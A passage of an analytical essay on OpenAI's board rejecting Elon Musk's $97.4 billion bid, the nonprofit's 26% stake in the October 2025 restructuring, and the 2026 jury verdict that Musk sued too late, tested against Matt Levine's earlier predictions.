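The board unanimously rejected the bid on February 14. Taylor, its chair, said that OpenAI was "not for sale" and called the bid Musk's "latest attempt to disrupt his competition". TheWrap's *OpenAI Rejects Elon Musk’s $97.4 Billion Bid to Buy the Company* reports that the board told Musk's lawyer in a letter that his offer to withdraw had added "new material conditions" and that the bid was therefore "not a bid at all". This was a weak reason, because Musk had offered to withdraw if OpenAI stopped selling, and any bidder has to withdraw when the owner decides not to sell.

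The board also wrote that the proposal, even as first presented, was not in the best interests of OpenAI's mission. This was a much better reason, and Chan Loui's analysis supports it. She told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI had opened the market by announcing a restructuring in which it would compensate the nonprofit, so its board had to consider unsolicited bids but did not have to accept them. The board could weigh the money, the effect on the charitable purpose and the bidder's credibility. That largely answers the question that had stumped Levine, because the board could reject the Chinese Communist Party or the disguised robot, whatever they offered.

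Nell Minow, a corporate governance expert, put the point more strongly in *Bret Taylor faced off against Elon Musk in the Twitter takeover drama* (Meyer, 2025). She said the directors would need a reason that had "nothing to do with money" to hand OpenAI to someone with different goals.

However, the mission was an awkward defence for a board that was planning to give up control. Musk said he wanted OpenAI to return to its original purpose, and Chan Loui took this to mean that the nonprofit might keep its mission and have $97.4 billion to spend on it. Under OpenAI's plan, the nonprofit would get shares and a different mission. Chan Loui said a charity can change its purpose only if the old one has become illegal, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. She thought OpenAI could perhaps argue that its purpose was impracticable, because investors would not fund a company the nonprofit controlled.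 But she called this "a very tough hurdle".

So the board had to believe that an independent OpenAI would serve humanity better than one owned by Musk's group. The board had some good arguments. Musk owned a competitor, which might raise antitrust problems, and he might demand seats on the nonprofit's board and fill them badly. But Chan Loui and Wiblin pointed out that he could answer that last concern by nominating respected AI scientists.

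Andrew Nussbaum, a lawyer for the board, went beyond defending its right to refuse. He said that Musk's bid "doesn't set a value for" the nonprofit, according to Kowatek's *This Week in AI*. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told Bloomberg that the board was "on perfectly solid footing" in saying no but could not ignore what the bid meant for valuing the nonprofit's assets. Chan Loui told Goldman that the bid "sets a floor", meaning that OpenAI would have to explain why the assets were worth less or why it was offering something better. But if OpenAI can go below the floor with a good explanation, the bid is only a starting point for argument. Levine's "fair value is set by the market" is also a little too strong, since one offer from a competitor isn't much of a market. Nussbaum's denial is harder to accept than either claim, because a cash offer three times the reported price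 is at least some evidence that the price was too low.

### Did Musk mean it?

OpenAI's lawyers argued that the bid contradicted Musk's own lawsuit. He had told the court that OpenAI's assets could not be "transferred away" for "private gain", but now he wanted the nonprofit to transfer them to him and his chosen investors. His offer to withdraw partly answered this objection, because he could say that he wanted no sale at all, but that if there had to be one, the charity should get the full price. That position is consistent for someone defending the charity, but less so for someone who also wants to be the buyer. Musk said he would return OpenAI to open source, and Kantrowitz noted that this would make it hard to reward investors who had put in billions.

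Kantrowitz emailed Toberoff to suggest that Musk had no real interest in buying OpenAI. Four minutes later Toberoff replied, "That's completely wrong." But Steve Jang, an investor at Kindred Ventures, told Goldman that Musk probably never expected the board to approve the bid. Kowatek's *Elon Musk’s full offer letter to buy OpenAI reveals five key details* pointed out that the inspection could give xAI sensitive information about its competitor and then give the buyers a reason to walk away.

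Musk's motives matter less to Levine's argument than whether he would have paid. A bidder who wants to hurt OpenAI but has $97.4 billion in cash still shows what someone will pay for the assets. Musk tried to get out of buying Twitter after it accepted his offer, but Twitter's board, which Taylor also chaired, sued him, and he eventually paid the full $44 billion. OpenAI's board could not have forced the purchase by signing Toberoff's letter, because the buyers had no obligation to complete it until both sides had negotiated a final agreement. That makes the $97.4 billion bid weaker evidence of what OpenAI's assets were worth than the $44 billion bid was for Twitter.

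## What the restructuring and the 2026 trial say about Levine's reading

On May 5, 2025, less than three months after rejecting Musk's bid, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business, which would still become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. When the deal closed in October, the nonprofit got a stake worth about $130 billion, a third more than Musk had offered. That fits Levine's idea that the bid would make a low price hard to defend. But OpenAI's valuation had risen so much that the nonprofit's terms may hardly have improved, and the 2026 trial of Musk's suit did not test the price.

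### A larger share or a more valuable company?

Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced that the nonprofit would also get more shares if the company reached a valuation milestone. The nonprofit's stake was 26%, according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which critics of the conversion published through Not For Private Gain. They said the nonprofit holds a warrant, a right to extra shares, that pays out if the shares' value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares that would be. Microsoft got about 27%, worth $135 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

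These figures imply a value of about $500 billion for the whole company, more than three times its valuation a year earlier. How much the nonprofit's terms improved depends on which early estimate was right. Before the bid, one press report put the nonprofit's stake at 25% or more, and another put it at about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain calculated that $30 billion was about 19% of OpenAI at its October 2024 valuation, but 9% at the $340 billion valuation that investors were reportedly discussing by January 2025. The table shows what each stake would have been worth at $500 billion, and how much the nonprofit gained by getting 26% instead.

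| Early estimate of the stake | Value of that share at $500 billion | Gain from getting 26% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% ($37.5 billion of $150 billion) | $125 billion | $5 billion |
| 19% ($30 billion of $157 billion) | $96 billion | $34 billion |
| 9% ($30 billion of $340 billion) | $44 billion | $86 billion |

If the 25% report was right, the nonprofit got almost the same share that OpenAI had been considering before the bid. If OpenAI meant to give it 9%, the nonprofit got nearly three times that. Both reports described unfinished talks, so neither is firm evidence of what OpenAI would have given the nonprofit if Musk had not bid.

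At the valuations of February 2025, a 26% stake would have been worth much less than Musk's offer. But the nonprofit has since done much better with shares than it would have with his cash. By May 2026 OpenAI was worth $852 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), and a quarter of that is $213 billion.

The nonprofit gave up the residual interest in exchange for its shares. If OpenAI made $500 billion over its lifetime, a 26% share would give the nonprofit $130 billion. Under the old terms, it would have received about $233 billion if Microsoft's cap was ten times its investment, as Levine assumed in his 2024 waterfall, but less than $10 billion with Chan Loui's cap of 100 times.

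Leaving out the warrant and any dilution, the nonprofit loses by the exchange if OpenAI's lifetime profits exceed about $360 billion under Levine's assumption about the cap, or about $3.7 trillion under Chan Loui's. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, used Levine's estimate to argue that the nonprofit had given up far more than it got, because OpenAI was considering going public at a $1 trillion valuation. The argument is good if Levine's guess about the cap was close. OpenAI has not disclosed the caps, so outsiders can't tell whether 26% was a fair price.

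### What the nonprofit kept

Fortune (2025) reported that Altman said it would "maybe be easier" to raise money as a "fully normal company". The day after the May announcement, Levine published a column titled *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*. The title suits the final deal, in which investors got shares without profit caps but a charity still chose the directors.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object, on conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the main ones:

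- Only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's safety committee can stop the company from releasing a model.
- The nonprofit has access to the company's research, models and employees.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors must have no seat on the company's board.
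- OpenAI must tell Delaware's attorney general in advance about significant changes in governance.

Not For Private Gain considered this a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan but a "significant downgrade" from the nonprofit's earlier control over management. At closing, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, so if they used the nonprofit's power to dismiss company directors, they would mostly be dismissing themselves. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit also lost its right to govern AGI, and Microsoft's rights no longer exclude AGI, an exclusion Musk had relied on in his first lawsuit.

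Musk's $97.4 billion bid is a poor benchmark for the final price because he offered to buy full control, and the nonprofit sold only part of it. OpenAI could therefore fairly pay less than his bid.

There is little evidence that the bid itself won the nonprofit better terms. The Delaware Department of Justice, which had hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal, said OpenAI dropped its original plan after "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Taylor wrote that OpenAI had made several changes because of its talks with the two offices. Neither announcement mentions Musk, but Jennings was describing her own work and OpenAI had no wish to give him credit. The attorneys general also faced pressure from former OpenAI employees and several charities, who had asked them to block the plan. Officials who doubted a $30 billion price could have pointed to Musk's offer, as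 Levine's argument suggests, but neither announcement shows that they did.

### From contract to charitable trust

Musk kept suing after OpenAI changed its plan. He had filed his federal case in California on August 5, 2024, and it originally contained 26 claims. In OpenAI's *Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), the company asked the judge to reject four of them without a trial, but all four survived:

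- **Breach of charitable trust:** OpenAI accepted Musk's gifts for a particular charitable purpose and used them for something else.
- **Fraud:** the defendants deceived Musk to get his money.
- **Constructive fraud:** they misled him while he was entitled to trust them, whether or not they intended to deceive him.
- **Unjust enrichment:** they kept a benefit that they could not fairly keep.

None of these required a signed contract, which Levine had found missing from the first suit. At the trial, Musk acknowledged that no contract had set the terms of his donation, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026). He said he had relied on OpenAI's founding mission and its corporate charter. "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," he testified. According to AI Law Wiki, he had dropped both fraud claims just before the trial and gone ahead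 with the other two.

Part of the case failed on Levine's other objection, standing. Musk had asked for a preliminary injunction, an order stopping the conversion until the trial, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused it in March 2025. In a later filing, OpenAI (2026) cited that refusal and a May 2025 order for her ruling that Musk lacked standing to bring derivative claims, in which a person sues to recover something for an organisation rather than for themselves. But she let Musk go to trial with claims about his own gifts.

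The rule that Levine and the nonprofit scholars had described stopped Musk from suing on the charity's behalf, but he still reached a jury as a donor. Levine's "Not really" was right about enforcing the mission in general but too pessimistic about a claim tied to particular gifts.

### Who would get the money

Because of the standing ruling, Musk had to seek any money for himself. The nonprofit was one of the defendants. In January 2026 he asked for disgorgement, which makes a defendant hand over wrongful gains. According to OpenAI, his damages expert, Paul Wazzan, calculated those gains by multiplying the value of the for-profit company by the nonprofit's share of it, then by the part of the nonprofit's value that he attributed to Musk's contributions.

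OpenAI's lawyers put the result at more than $100 billion, and Public Notice's *Musk aims to kneecap OpenAI with Altman trollsuit* put it at $134 billion. The nonprofit's stake was worth $130 billion at the October 2025 valuation, so an award of $100 billion would have credited Musk with 77% of it. By OpenAI's count, he had given less than a third of the nonprofit's cash donations. A 77% share would be large even if, as he could argue, his reputation and his help with recruiting counted for more than the money.

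When Wazzan was asked how much of the wrongful gain belonged to the nonprofit, he answered, "All of it." Musk wanted a court to make the charity pay him about as much as the $97.4 billion he had offered to pay it for its assets a year earlier.

On April 7, less than three weeks before the trial, Musk changed his request. He now asked the court to award any money to the nonprofit, remove Altman from his job and from the nonprofit's board, and undo the October restructuring. This was much closer to his public position, but it raised the standing problem again. OpenAI's lawyers objected that recovering money for the nonprofit was the kind of derivative claim the judge had already rejected. They added that under California law only a director, a set number of members or the attorney general can ask a court to remove a nonprofit's director.

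Musk had also done little to prepare a case against the restructuring. According to OpenAI, he did not try to stop it when he learned of the terms in September 2025. His own expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, testified that his "concern is not this [2025] transaction itself" but earlier changes. In March 2026 Musk's lawyer told the judge that he would mention the restructuring at trial, but not in much detail. The jury was therefore unlikely to consider whether 26% was a fair price, the question Levine thought the bid had raised.

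### What came out at the trial

The three-week trial began in Oakland in late April. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the jury, "You can't steal a charity." He compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos, the Daily Journal reported. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had attached no conditions to his gifts and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026).

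Levine had expected the case to end before Musk could get much out of discovery, but Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private journal. In 2017 Brockman had written, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He testified that his stake was now worth almost $30 billion, and Molo asked why he had not given most of it to the nonprofit, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). This embarrassed OpenAI and was useful to Musk's case, but Levine had been thinking of information that would help xAI build a better model.

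Musk had to answer questions too. Asked whether xAI had used OpenAI's models to train its own chatbot, Grok, he said, "Partly."

### A verdict about timing

On May 18, 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," she said, according to Michigan Public (2026).

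A statute of limitations sets a deadline for suing, and the time usually starts to run when the plaintiff knows, or should know, about the alleged conduct. *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026) reports that the jury found Musk knew before August 5, 2021, three years before he filed. Musk had testified that he realised what was happening in three phases, the last beginning around 2022 (The Ringer, 2026). But by August 2021 OpenAI had created its capped-profit company and given Microsoft an exclusive licence.

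Both sides had agreed to a verdict form that put the deadline question first, so the jurors stopped after answering it. They did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had broken it, or whether anyone had profited unfairly. Molo emphasised this after the verdict and said the evidence on charitable trust was "quite strong in our favor". The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* called the verdict "a statement about timing, not purpose".

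Levine correctly predicted that Musk would get no relief and that the case would not settle. But the verdict gives little support to his legal reasoning, because the jury did not have to decide whether a donor without a contract can enforce a charity's purpose.

Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, saying the decision would create "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. That overstates the ruling's effect, since a court can reject a late claim without approving of what the defendant did. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because whether Musk had sued in time was a question of fact, Fortune (2026) reported. Appeals courts are usually reluctant to overturn factual findings.

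Musk also still had antitrust claims that the jury had not considered. Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that by May 26 his lawyers were preparing both the appeal and a possible second phase of the case on those claims. Swift thought three weeks of testimony about how fiercely AI companies compete had not made them any easier to prove.
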